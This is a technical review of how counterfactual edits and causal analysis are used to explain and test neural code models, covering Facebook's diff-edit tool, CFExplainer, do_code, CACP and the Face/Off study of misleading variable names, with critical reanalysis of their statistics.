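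This assumption doesn't account for how many edits a search tries. Suppose a model classifies a diff correctly and is right about 95% of edited versions. The search tries 1,000 natural edits, only 10 of which change the correct answer. The prediction will change for 9 or 10 of those, but it will also wrongly change for about 50 of the other 990. More than 80% of the reversals would be mistakes.

A developer can spot some of these mistakes because the edit makes no sense. For example, the only edit that reverses a predicted slowdown may be to `genUIElementToRender`, which has nothing to do with speed. Cito and colleagues treat such an edit as a sign that the original prediction was wrong. They report a strong correlation between nonsensical edits and wrong predictions but give no figures. The model may instead have been right about the original diff and wrong about the edited version.

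### How the search works

The tool finds replacements with a masked language model, which fills in blanked-out tokens as CodeBERT does in training. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Blank out one token of the diff.
2. Let the masked language model propose several plausible tokens for the blank.
3. Query the classifier with each proposal. If the prediction changes, record the edit as an explanation.
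4. After trying every token, take the most promising one that failed. Add each of the other tokens to it in turn, blank out both, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Keep enlarging the most promising set for a fixed number of rounds.

Cito and colleagues do not define "most promising", but the algorithm records the classifier's score after each edit, so it presumably picks the set that lowered the score most. They show a developer at most five explanations, starting with the edits that give the original prediction the lowest score.

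For the earlier program `read ( ) ; x = buf ;`, the masked language model might propose `write` for `read` and `tmp` for `buf`.

| Edit | Either-cue model | Both-cue model |
|---|---|---|
| `read` becomes `write` | label stays | label disappears |
| `buf` becomes `tmp` | label stays | label disappears |
| both | label disappears | label disappears |

Reversing the prediction takes at least two changes to the input for the either-cue model, but only one for the both-cue model. Counterfactuals can therefore distinguish the two models, which Shapley values and wheat could not.

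The difference arises because a monotone model keeps making the same prediction as long as any sufficient set of tokens remains intact. To reverse the prediction by deletion, an edit must therefore remove at least one token from every sufficient set. The either-cue model has two separate sufficient sets, `read` and `buf`, so both tokens must be removed. In the both-cue model, every sufficient set contains both tokens, so removing either one is enough.

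Like greedy rationalization, this search can keep an irrelevant token after an arbitrary first choice. In the either-cue model, no single replacement lowers the score, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the search starts with the opening bracket and then adds `read`, it reverses the prediction only after adding `buf`, and the final set of `(`, `read` and `buf` still includes the irrelevant bracket.

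### Consistent and nearby changes

Before settling on the design, Cito and colleagues showed about ten predictions each to three engineers who knew the tasks well, and asked what they thought of different counterfactuals. The engineers disliked edits that changed a class name in an import statement but nowhere else, so the tool replaces a name wherever it occurs in the diff. Explanations with one change near the top of a diff and another near the bottom also confused them, so the tool prioritizes changes that are close together.

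Preferring changes that are close together makes explanations easier to read but not more accurate. A model may well depend on two lines that are far apart, and the tool would rank an explanation that changes both below a more compact one.

Consistent replacement may only rename something harmlessly, which would conflict with the requirement that the correct answer change. The counterfactual for the name `content` appears to do this, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to an explanation as Cito and colleagues define it.

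The engineers also asked for edits a developer could act on. Cito and colleagues considered changing only the lines the diff adds, but decided against it because the models' input also includes the deleted lines and the surrounding code.

### Thirty predictions and three users

For the main study, Cito and colleagues drew 30 predictions at random and showed them, with counterfactuals, to three engineers and researchers from teams that used the models. The users rated each explanation and judged whether the prediction itself was right. The published percentages fit 20 predictions about speed and 10 about screenshots, which gives these counts:

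| Task | Predictions | Explanation useful | Correctly judged the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Screenshot | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 25 (83.3%) | 26 (86.6%) |

The users found nine of the explanations very useful. Most complaints were about implausible edits, such as a call to a method that the class does not have. One explanation contained too many changes because the tool had replaced a recurring name everywhere. When a prediction was right, the users said the explanation pointed to code they already suspected, although one warned that this could be confirmation bias. An unreasonable explanation was the strongest clue that a prediction was wrong.

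Some engineers at one company could understand the counterfactuals and mostly liked them. We can't conclude that the counterfactuals improved anyone's judgment, because nobody judged the same predictions without them. Cito and colleagues also don't report how many of the 30 predictions were right. If 24 were, a user who trusted every prediction would have scored 80%.

The sample is also too small for precise estimates. If the 30 judgments had been independent, 26 correct would be compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because only three people made the judgments, so they were not independent.

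### Replacing tokens or removing them

Cito and colleagues also compared their tool with SEDC, a 2014 method that removes words from a document until its classification changes. They used the model for untrusted data because experts had already recorded why particular diffs were risky. They counted an explanation as a match if at least half of its tokens overlapped with the experts' reasons. If both methods produced a match, they favored the shorter explanation.

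The tool won or tied on 10 of 11 diffs. Much of its advantage came from four diffs on which SEDC found no explanation. On the other seven, the tool won five times, tied once and lost once, but the average lengths of the two methods' explanations never differed by more than one token. The tool's explanations averaged between about two and five tokens per diff.

The choice of diffs favored the tool. Cito and colleagues started with 30 diffs and kept only the 11 for which their own method found a counterfactual of up to five tokens. SEDC might have succeeded on some of the other 19, and a fair comparison would have counted those as failures for the tool. Two of the researchers also judged the matches themselves. The comparison suggests that replacement can find reversals that removal misses, but 11 diffs chosen this way can't establish how often it does.

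If the tool finds short counterfactuals for only 11 of 30 predictions, many developers will get no explanation. Even when it succeeds, it takes from 30 seconds for a small diff to 10 minutes for a very large one, so a developer could not use it interactively. Facebook could instead run it in the background and attach the results to the code review.

### Looking for a faster search

Lutnik (2024) compared four ways to search in *Characterizing Counterfactual Explanation Search Spaces*, a thesis that Cito supervised at TU Wien. The test programs were C++ functions with known vulnerabilities from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU.

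- Exhaustive search tries every change to one or two units of the program.
- Greedy search starts with single changes and keeps extending one of them, with better candidates more likely to be chosen.
- Genetic search maintains a pool of edited programs. It tends to discard those that have done little to lower the model's confidence, and it combines or further edits the rest.
- Gradient-guided search ranks tokens by how the model's output responds to small changes in their internal representation, and deletes them one at a time.

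| Search | Average time per counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Genetic | 2.55 s |
| Greedy | 4.46 s |
| Exhaustive | 6.94 s |
| Gradient-guided | 97.21 s |

Greedy search found a first counterfactual fastest, which is what matters to a waiting developer. It took 0.61 seconds on average when it replaced tokens with random ones from the same function. Exhaustive search was the slowest, partly because it starts with the function header, which rarely has anything to do with the vulnerability.

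Finding counterfactuals took longer with natural replacements from a masked language model than with random tokens. Greedy search averaged 9.55 seconds per counterfactual with the masked language model and 1.85 seconds with random tokens, while exhaustive search averaged about 820 and 34 seconds. The exhaustive search times are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 6.94 seconds. Lutnik probably pooled all the runs for one calculation and averaged over different settings for the other, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact times.

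The gradient-guided search found a counterfactual in only 10% of its runs, and the failed runs account for its high average time. It may have failed so often because of how it uses gradients. According to the thesis, the program calculates how much each token supports the opposite label, "not vulnerable", and deletes the token that supports it most. That would push the prediction away from "not vulnerable", which is the label the search is trying to reach. If the program does work this way, deleting the tokens that most support "vulnerable" would be a better test of gradients. However, Cito and colleagues also failed to get useful explanations from gradients. The method they tried moves gradually from a blank to the real token, and there is no meaningful code halfway between the two.

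A larger problem is that the detectors are unreliable. The four that Lutnik tested missed between 43% and 47% of the vulnerable functions, and for one detector no search found a counterfactual. But exhaustive search found an average of 286 counterfactuals per run, each with at most two changes. A vulnerable function is unlikely to have hundreds of such small repairs. Most of these reversals probably came from broken code or unstable predictions, so finding them faster would not make them better explanations.

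### Taking the edit from another program

Searching token by token is awkward when the repair is a whole new block of code. *A user-centred evaluation of DisCERN* (Wijekoon and Wiratunga, 2023) describes a method, DisCERN, that takes the repair from an existing program. It finds the training function most similar to the vulnerable one among those the detector classifies as safe. It then ranks the vulnerable function's tokens with LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictions for many altered copies of the input. Finally, it replaces the vulnerable function's statements with the matching ones from the safe function until the prediction changes, starting with the statements that contain the highest-ranked tokens.

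| Language | Predictions reversed | Statements changed | Average length of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 96.5% | 13.9 | 44.6 statements |
| C | 85.5% | 8.4 | 24.8 statements |
| C# | 97.6% | 13.2 | 27.7 statements |

DisCERN nearly always succeeds, but its edits are a third to a half the size of the function. Wijekoon and Wiratunga argue that large edits suit repairs, which often add code such as error handling. However, they are a poor guide to what the model relied on, because most of the changed statements may have had no influence on the prediction. The success rate is also high partly because the functions come from a public test suite that often includes both a flawed function and its corrected version, so the nearest safe function may be the official fix. Real projects rarely contain such corrected versions.

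DisCERN was tested with more users than the Facebook tool. Wijekoon and Wiratunga recruited programmers online and gave 78 of them DisCERN's counterfactuals and 68 of them LIME's highlights, for the same three Java functions. The counterfactuals steered users toward correct repairs and made complex code less mentally demanding, but participants accepted LIME's highlights more readily, perhaps because highlights are more familiar. People may therefore prefer one kind of explanation and work better with another, a difference that could not be seen from the Facebook ratings.

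A large language model can also write the edit. *iFlip* (2026) reports that a single attempt often fails to change the prediction on ordinary text. Its method therefore gives the language model the classifier's confidence and the words that most influenced the prediction, then prompts it to try again. *VISION* (2025) uses a language model to make vulnerable functions safe and safe functions vulnerable with as few changes as possible, then uses the pairs to train a detector that works on program graphs. The researchers tested it on only one class of vulnerability, failures to check input properly, and acknowledge that some edits may be unrealistic. An edit can look natural without changing the correct label, so someone still has to check it.

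### Deleting edges from a program graph

Many vulnerability detectors take as input a graph in which each node is a statement and each edge shows that one statement depends on another for data or for whether it runs. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents CFExplainer, which looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the prediction from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable".

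A real vulnerability in FFmpeg illustrates how CFExplainer works. The program reads a chunk size from a web server without checking whether it is negative, uses it to calculate how much to write, and then writes past the end of a buffer. An explainer that looks for influential code might highlight the lines that write to the buffer. In the illustration, CFExplainer removes only the edge from the line that reads the chunk size to the line that calculates the amount, which points the developer to the unchecked chunk size.

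#### The edge mask

Trying every combination of edges would take too long, so CFExplainer turns the search into a smooth optimization problem. Let A be a table with a 1 for each edge in the graph and a 0 everywhere else. CFExplainer gives each edge an adjustable number, and a function σ turns that number into a strength between 0 and 1. With M as the table of adjustable numbers, the altered graph is

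Ã = A ⊙ σ(M)

where ⊙ means that each entry of A is multiplied by the matching strength. CFExplainer then adjusts M to minimize

loss = α × P(original label | Ã) + (1 − α) × distance(Ã, A)

The first part falls as the detector becomes less confident in its original prediction, and the second falls as the altered graph gets closer to the real one. Raising α increases the weight on reversing the prediction relative to keeping the graph intact.

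CFExplainer starts with random numbers and takes 800 optimization steps for each program. It then selects the eight weakest edges and tests every combination of them, using at most 255 queries, to find combinations whose removal reverses the prediction. The smallest one it finds may not be the smallest in the whole graph, because it tests only these eight edges.

This method suits researchers who can run the detector themselves, because the optimization depends on how the detector's score responds to a slight change in the strength of each edge. Ordinary queries do not return that information, although Chu and colleagues describe the method as black-box.

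#### Results against other explainers

Chu and colleagues compared CFExplainer with six other explainers on four graph detectors. Some, such as GNNExplainer, look for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction, while others rank edges by importance. The test functions contained real vulnerabilities from open-source projects, and the researchers knew which lines the fix had changed. An explanation counted as a hit if it included any of those lines. The F1 score also accounts for how many of the changed lines an explanation included and how many irrelevant ones it added.

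| Detector | Hits, CFExplainer | Hits, best other explainer | F1, CFExplainer | F1, best other explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 61.2% | 59.1% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| GGNN | 61.3% | 61.3% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| GIN | 60.1% | 54.9% | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| GraphConv | 53.8% | 53.1% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Chu and colleagues report that CFExplainer improves the hit rate by 12% to 28% over the average of all six rivals. It clearly beats the best rival only on GIN. On GraphConv, the percentages suggest a sample of about 320 functions, so its lead would be only two functions. The researchers also appear to have chosen CFExplainer's α for each detector using results on the test programs, while the other explainers kept settings from earlier work. For every method, only about one in seven highlighted lines was part of the fix.

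CFExplainer did better on the other main measure, the share of explanations whose removal reverses the prediction. It led on all four detectors for every number of edges. We would expect this, because CFExplainer optimizes for reversal, unlike an explainer that looks for a sufficient subgraph.

The detectors were weak. Their accuracy was 71% to 72%, and they found only 45% to 53% of the vulnerable functions. These figures and the detectors' precision imply that the test data had about two safe functions for every vulnerable one, so a detector that labelled every function safe would have been right about 67% of the time. Chu and colleagues explained only the correct detections of vulnerable functions, and they acknowledge that an unreliable detector undermines the explanations.

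#### What deleting edges leaves out

Removing an edge leaves the program's statements unchanged, and usually no source code corresponds to the altered graph. The result can therefore show the developer where to look, but not how to change the code. The detector also has to classify a kind of graph that was not in its training data.

Deletion is also less suited to the many vulnerabilities caused by a missing check, where the natural repair adds statements and dependencies. In one of CFExplainer's examples, a function in the network tool tcpdump copied a name into a buffer without marking where the text ended. The fix limited the length of the copy and added the end marker. CFExplainer identified the copying line but could not represent the missing step.

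More recent methods for graphs allow other edits. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also permits adding edges and changing node properties, and gives an example in which such edits change a model's classification of a molecule from mutagenic to non-mutagenic. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares explainers that can add edges as well as remove them. For code, added edges would also have to correspond to something a programmer could write.

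### Reversals in generated code

A code generator has no single label to reverse, and its output may differ every time. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, deal with both problems by choosing one property of the output and measuring how often it appears. Provost was also one of the inventors of SEDC. Their method works as follows:

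1. Run the prompt several times and let a classifier score each output for the chosen property.
2. Combine the scores into one number, such as an average, and check that it exceeds a chosen threshold.
3. Mask each word or sentence of the prompt in turn, run the new prompt the same number of times and calculate the number again.
4. Report every part whose masking brings the number below the threshold.
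5. Try combinations of the remaining parts, smallest first, and skip any that contain an explanation already found.

Removing "horrible" from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" raised the average sentiment of 100 stories from negative to positive. Whether this edit counts as an explanation depends on the threshold the user sets. It would not count if the user had asked for negative stories to be rare, because many of the new stories were still negative.

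The result also depends on the number of runs, and Goethals and colleagues mostly used ten. Suppose a prompt produces the property 60% of the time and the threshold is five outputs out of ten. Masking an irrelevant word would still bring the count below five in about 17% of tests, by chance. With 15 irrelevant words in the prompt, the method would almost certainly report at least one of them. Rerunning each reported explanation with fresh samples would expose most of these errors.

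Goethals and colleagues studied political leaning, toxicity and sentiment, but their method could also work for code if a test suite or vulnerability scanner replaced the classifier. The explanation would then be the smallest part of a request that makes the generated program fail its tests or contain a vulnerability.

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (May 2026) tested three models in five programming languages and found that changing one character of a prompt can turn secure generated code into vulnerable code. A typing error doesn't change what the user wants, so this is evidence of fragility rather than a counterfactual explanation in the sense of Cito and colleagues. *Success is in the Details* (2025) tests for the opposite failure. It makes small changes to a programming problem that require a different solution, then checks whether the model's program changes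 accordingly.

Esmaeili's tool TokenScope lets the user change a model's output instead of its prompt. After the model has written a program, the user selects a token and sees the most probable alternatives. The user picks one, or types something else, and the model continues from there. In one example, a small Qwen model writes a sorting function, and the user replaces `return` with `print`. TokenScope keeps both versions as branches of a tree, so the user can compare the two continuations.

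This kind of edit shows how the rest of the program depended on one earlier choice, but not which part of the request led to that choice. If the model samples its tokens at random, the user has to generate several continuations from each branch to distinguish the effect of the edit from random variation. TokenScope also displays the gap in probability between the two most likely candidates for each token. Where the gap is small, the model could easily have written the other version, so these are good places to try an edit first.

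TokenScope needs the model's token probabilities and attention weights, which rules out most closed models. It can group tokens into expressions and statements only for Python, and only if the generated code parses. Esmaeili reports no user study, so it remains untested whether these branches help programmers find errors.

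## Testing the effect of one property, such as variable names

To test whether a model generally relies on function names more than on what the functions do, researchers change one property in many programs, keep everything else the same, and average the change in the model's output. A counterfactual for one diff can't support such a general claim, because it can only show what one prediction depended on, such as the call `genHandle`.

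### The average effect

Let P₁ to Pₙ be the programs, Pᵢ′ the version of Pᵢ with the property changed, and Y(P) the outcome for a program P. The outcome can be the score of a prediction, or simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average effect is

(1/n) Σ [Y(Pᵢ′) − Y(Pᵢ)]

Individual effects can cancel. Suppose a researcher renames the variables in four programs:

| Program | Score before | Score after | Change |
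|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |

The average effect is 0, although every score changed. The absolute average, which ignores the signs, is 0.25. The signed average shows whether renaming makes the model better or worse overall, and the absolute average measures how much its scores depend on the names. Random variation also raises the absolute average, so a model that samples its answers would have a positive absolute average even if nobody edited the programs.

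The result also depends on which programs the researcher picks. If every program in a collection contains cue A and half also contain cue B, deleting cue A stops the either-cue model from predicting the label in the half without B, and stops the both-cue model from predicting it in the half with B. The average effect is −0.5 for both models. If every program contained both cues, the average effect would be 0 for the either-cue model and −1 for the both-cue model.

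### Changes that leave behavior alone

Most of these experiments use semantics-preserving changes, after which a model that judged programs only by their behavior would give the same answer. Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, used seven such changes, and Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CoCoFuzzing*, used ten. The main kinds are:

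| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `other` becomes `var0` everywhere |
| Reorder independent statements | `x = 1; y = 2;` becomes `y = 2; x = 1;` |
| Exchange loop or branch forms | a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop, a `switch` becomes a chain of `if` statements |
| Reverse a Boolean variable | `done = false` becomes `done = true`, and every use of `done` is negated |
| Add unused code | a variable that nothing reads, or a loop whose condition is always false |
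| Disguise a number | `x = 1.0` becomes `x = 1.0 + 0.1 - 0.1` |

Despite their name, some of these changes can alter a program's behavior. Computers round decimal fractions, so adding 0.1 and then subtracting it can leave a slightly different number. Wei and colleagues also duplicate assignments that contain no method call, but their description of the rule would allow `x = x + 1`, which gives a different result when it runs twice. Rabin and Alipour acknowledge that one of their changes, wrapping code in a `try` block, alters how the program handles errors.

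#### Early rates for code2vec and code2seq

Rabin and Alipour made about four million altered Java methods and counted how often the predicted name changed. The figures are now only of historical interest, because both models date from 2018 and are tiny by current standards. The table compares versions trained on a small and a large dataset, each tested on methods from the dataset it was trained on.

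| Change | code2vec, small | code2vec, large | code2seq, small | code2seq, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 54.9% | 42.1% | 57.2% | 47.0% |
| Reorder statements | 71.8% | 56.9% | 57.0% | 43.5% |
| Exchange loop forms | 59.4% | 46.5% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| `switch` to `if` | 68.7% | 30.3% | 61.8% | 29.1% |
| Reverse a Boolean | 53.9% | 47.8% | 54.3% | 51.4% |
| Add `try` and `catch` | 46.9% | 35.9% | 48.3% | 35.4% |
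| Add an unused variable | 40.0% | 31.2% | 45.6% | 37.4% |

In one case, code2vec correctly named a method `compareTo`, but predicted `getCount` after Rabin and Alipour renamed the variable `other` to `var0`. Reordering affected code2vec more than code2seq, probably because code2vec treats each syntax-tree path as a single unit. code2seq reads a path node by node in both directions, so it can recognize a reversed path.

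These rates look alarming, but most of the changes replaced one wrong name with another. For code2seq with the large dataset, renaming had these results:

| Before and after renaming | Share of altered programs |
|---|---|
| correct, then correct | 14.5% |
| correct, then wrong | 4.7% |
| wrong, then correct | 2.3% |
| wrong, then the same wrong name | 38.4% |
| wrong, then a different wrong name | 40.0% |

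The prediction changed in 47% of cases, but accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points, from 19.2% to 16.9%. Correctness changed in 7.0% of cases, counting both correct predictions that became wrong and wrong ones that became correct. About a quarter of the initially correct predictions became wrong. A developer choosing a tool would care most about the fall in accuracy, while someone studying what the model relies on would care more about the 47%.

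Wei and colleagues reported larger losses, including an 85% fall in the performance of a code summarization model. Their tool applies up to three changes to each program and selects those that activate the most new neurons, so the 85% figure measures the loss on selected test cases, not the average effect of any one property.

### Comparing code that already exists: do_code

Some properties, such as whether a method contains a bug, are hard to add or remove. Researchers can instead compare existing collections of buggy and fixed code, but the collections may differ in other ways, such as method length. Length would be a confounder (a factor that influences both the property under study and the outcome) if longer methods contained more bugs and were also harder for a model to predict. The model could then do worse on buggy code even if the bugs had no effect.

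Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, present do_code, which applies standard methods of causal inference to this problem. The user begins by drawing a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

```
         size of method
          /          \
         v            v
    buggy code ---> prediction error
```

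The question is what would happen if someone intervened and made all the code buggy, or all of it fixed, regardless of its size. Palacio and colleagues write such an intervention as do(T = t), where T is the property. In the graph, it removes the arrow from size to buggy code. With Y as the outcome and z as a value of the confounder, the two quantities to compare are

observed: p(Y | T = t) = Σ p(Y | t, z) × p(z | t)

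under intervention: p(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ p(Y | t, z) × p(z)

with both sums running over z. The observed figure weights each size by how common it is among buggy methods, or among fixed ones. The adjusted figure uses the same mix of sizes for both. The average treatment effect is the difference between the average outcomes under the two interventions.

Suppose the model's error is 1 on every short method and 3 on every long one, whether or not the method contains a bug. If 80% of buggy methods and 20% of fixed methods are long, the average errors are 2.6 and 1.4, so bugs appear to increase the error. If half of all methods are long, the average adjusted for length is 2 for both groups, and the effect of bugs is 0.

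#### The case of buggy code

Palacio and colleagues applied do_code to 64,722 Java methods in buggy and fixed versions. They measured cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the actual tokens. The distributions for buggy and fixed code were very different, with a distance between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.73 for a recurrent network and 0.67 for a small GPT-2 model. After adjustment for confounders, the effects on cross-entropy were only −0.0003 and −0.0002. Method size correlated strongly with cross-entropy, at 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.88 for GPT-2. Palacio and colleagues conclude that confounding explains the apparent influence of bugs.

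The evidence that bugs made almost no difference is stronger than the evidence that size explains the large distances. The distances between distributions and the difference in cross-entropy are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. Palacio and colleagues appear to have calculated the distances from averages of repeated resamples. With so many methods, those averages barely vary, so even a trivial difference can separate the two distributions almost completely. Size confounds the comparison only if buggy and fixed methods differ in size, and here they are versions of the same methods. The unadjusted difference in cross-entropy would show how much the adjustment removed.

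do_code ends with tests that try to refute the estimate. Replacing the property with random values should reduce the effect to zero, while adding an irrelevant random variable or dropping some of the data should leave it unchanged. The estimate for bugs passed. An estimate for removing comments did not, as the recurrent network's effect fell from 0.0023 to 0.0011 when Palacio and colleagues added a random variable. No test of this kind can confirm that the causal graph includes every real confounder.

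The choice of graph can greatly change the estimated effect. For pairs of methods that differed only in details such as names, literals and layout, the estimated effect of those details on the recurrent network was 0.63 with one way of using the graph and 0.0008 with another. Researchers avoid this problem when they can rename the variables themselves, because they can compare each program with its own renamed version.

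### Testing programming concepts: CACP

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, used direct edits to study four concepts: control flow (the order in which statements run), data flow (how values pass between variables), data types, and the naming of variables. Their framework, Counterfactual Analysis for Programming Concept Predicates (CACP), works as follows:

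1. Take a correct solution to a Python programming problem and make a change that should affect only one concept.
2. Run the changed solution to confirm that it still passes the problem's tests.
3. Cut off the end of both versions at the same place.
4. Ask the model to complete each one, and test the results.

The effect for one program is 1 if exactly one of the two completions passes and 0 if both do. Hooda and colleagues discard programs for which both fail. The average mutation effect is the average over the remaining programs. Gains and losses can't cancel because both count as 1.

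The table gives the range across ten models, including StarCoder and versions of Llama 2, Code Llama and PaLM 2. Hooda and colleagues did not test data types, because Python does not require programmers to declare them.

| Concept | Change | Shorter problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | negate an `if` condition and exchange the two branches | 16–25% | 26–33% |
| Control flow | swap independent statements | 5–13% | 5–13% |
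| Data flow | give a variable a new name from its second definition onward | 5–22% | 18–34% |
| Naming | replace variable names with random letters | 12–25% | 13–29% |
| Naming | shuffle the names among the variables | 15–29% | 16–25% |

Larger models usually did better. On the shorter problems, random names had an effect of 24.6% on the smallest Llama 2 model and 14.4% on the largest. Training on code also helped with names, but not consistently with control flow.

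Hooda and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully understand these concepts and describe the effects as drops in accuracy of up to 33%. But the effects can also count programs that the model completes correctly only after the change, so an absolute effect of 33% may reflect a smaller drop in accuracy. Some completions would also change after almost any edit. The effect of swapping independent statements gives a rough estimate of how often this happens, and the effects of renaming are usually about two or three times as large. The data-flow result for shorter problems is based on only 22 programs.

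The large effect of exchanging branches may come partly from unfamiliar conditions. In StarCoder's training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as its opposite, `<=`. Changing `>` to `<=` lowered StarCoder's success rate by 16.9 percentage points, but changing `<=` to `>` lowered it by only 1.5. A model that can recognize that the branches can be exchanged might still write worse code after a rare condition.

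### Face/Off: missing names and misleading names

Random letters remove the information in a name, while a name from another program replaces it with false information. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separated the two in Face/Off, a framework published in September 2026. It presents each program in four versions:

- **Original names**, such as `mean_absolute_deviation(numbers)`.
- **Similar names**, chosen with CodeBERT to be close in meaning and natural.
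- **Placeholders**, such as `func0(para0)`.
- **Misleading names**, taken from an unrelated "donor" program, such as `even_odd_count(num)`.

Shen and colleagues rename only what the snippet defines. They keep the names of outside functions, because changing one would make the code call something else. The code therefore still contains some informative names after the others are replaced with placeholders.

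The experiments covered four tasks. In matching, a model decides whether a description fits the code, and half of the descriptions are wrong. In search, it ranks code by similarity to a description. In summarization, it describes the code in one sentence, and ROUGE-L measures the overlap with a human description. In completion, it finishes a function without seeing a description of the problem, and the finished function has to pass tests. The first three tasks use 600 samples. Scores are out of 100.

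| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Matching | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
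| Search | Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summarization | GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.8 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Summarization | Llama 3 70B | 17.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| Summarization | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Summarization | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Summarization | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.2 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Summarization | CodeBERT | 19.5 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
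| Summarization | CodeT5 | 22.6 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Summarization | GraphCodeBERT | 20.1 | 15.9 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| Completion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Completion | Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Misleading names gave the lowest score in every row. Placeholders did much less harm in completion, where the models could see part of the working code, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved. In matching, the models mostly erred by rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of them with the original names but 39.2% with misleading names. Elsewhere, Shen and colleagues report a matching accuracy of 71.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo with placeholders, so the main results probably switch its scores for similar names and placeholders.

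The summarization scores are the weakest evidence. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each program, GPT-3.5-turbo still scored 15.0 on ROUGE-L, the same as for intact programs with placeholders. The ROUGE-L score evidently depends heavily on mentioning the right words, so it is a poor measure of whether the model followed the code.

Function names seem to matter most. Replacing one function name gave an average summarization score of 16.8, compared with 18.5 for a parameter name and 19.0 for a local variable name, even though the function name usually appeared only once.

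#### Do the outputs follow the misleading names?

A lower score could mean that misleading names merely confuse a model. To test whether the names steer it toward a particular answer, Shen and colleagues had each model choose between the correct description and the description of the donor program.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
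| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Replacing names with placeholders made almost no difference for three of the models, so the rest of the code was enough for them to identify the right description. Yet when the names were misleading, the same models followed them and chose the donor's description in 21% to 27% of cases.

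A test with only two choices can't fully show whether misleading names steer a model toward the donor's description or just confuse it, because a model that guessed at random would also pick that description half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52.4% is close to that rate. Including a third, unrelated description would have helped distinguish the two effects. The summaries provide some evidence of steering, since those written for code with misleading names resembled the donor's description more than a random one, though they resembled the correct description most.

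In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly completed a function that calculates the mean absolute deviation of some numbers, both with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model's completion counted even and odd numbers instead of using the average that the existing code had just calculated.

#### When the code settles the answer

Names can be legitimate evidence in all four tasks, so Shen and colleagues added a test in which the model did not need them. They selected 317 Python variables whose types follow from nearby code, such as a variable set to an empty list, and asked the model to identify each type. They changed only that variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a name that usually goes with a different type.

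| Variable's name | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the results differed significantly from those with the original names. GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with misleading names than with placeholders, the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on the names. The models can evidently ignore a name when the code nearby answers the question. But this test made a much smaller edit than the others, which renamed everything the snippet defined, and many of its questions were easy. Renaming every variable in these programs would show how much of the difference in results between the tests comes from the task.

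#### Attempts to reduce the effect

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt for summarization. One included examples with altered names and correct answers. The other warned the model that names might have changed and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Each recovered some of the performance lost to misleading names, but even together they did not recover all of it.

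For smaller models, they changed the training data. CodeT5's summarization scores are typical:

| Training data | Original | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| original names | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| half of each | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

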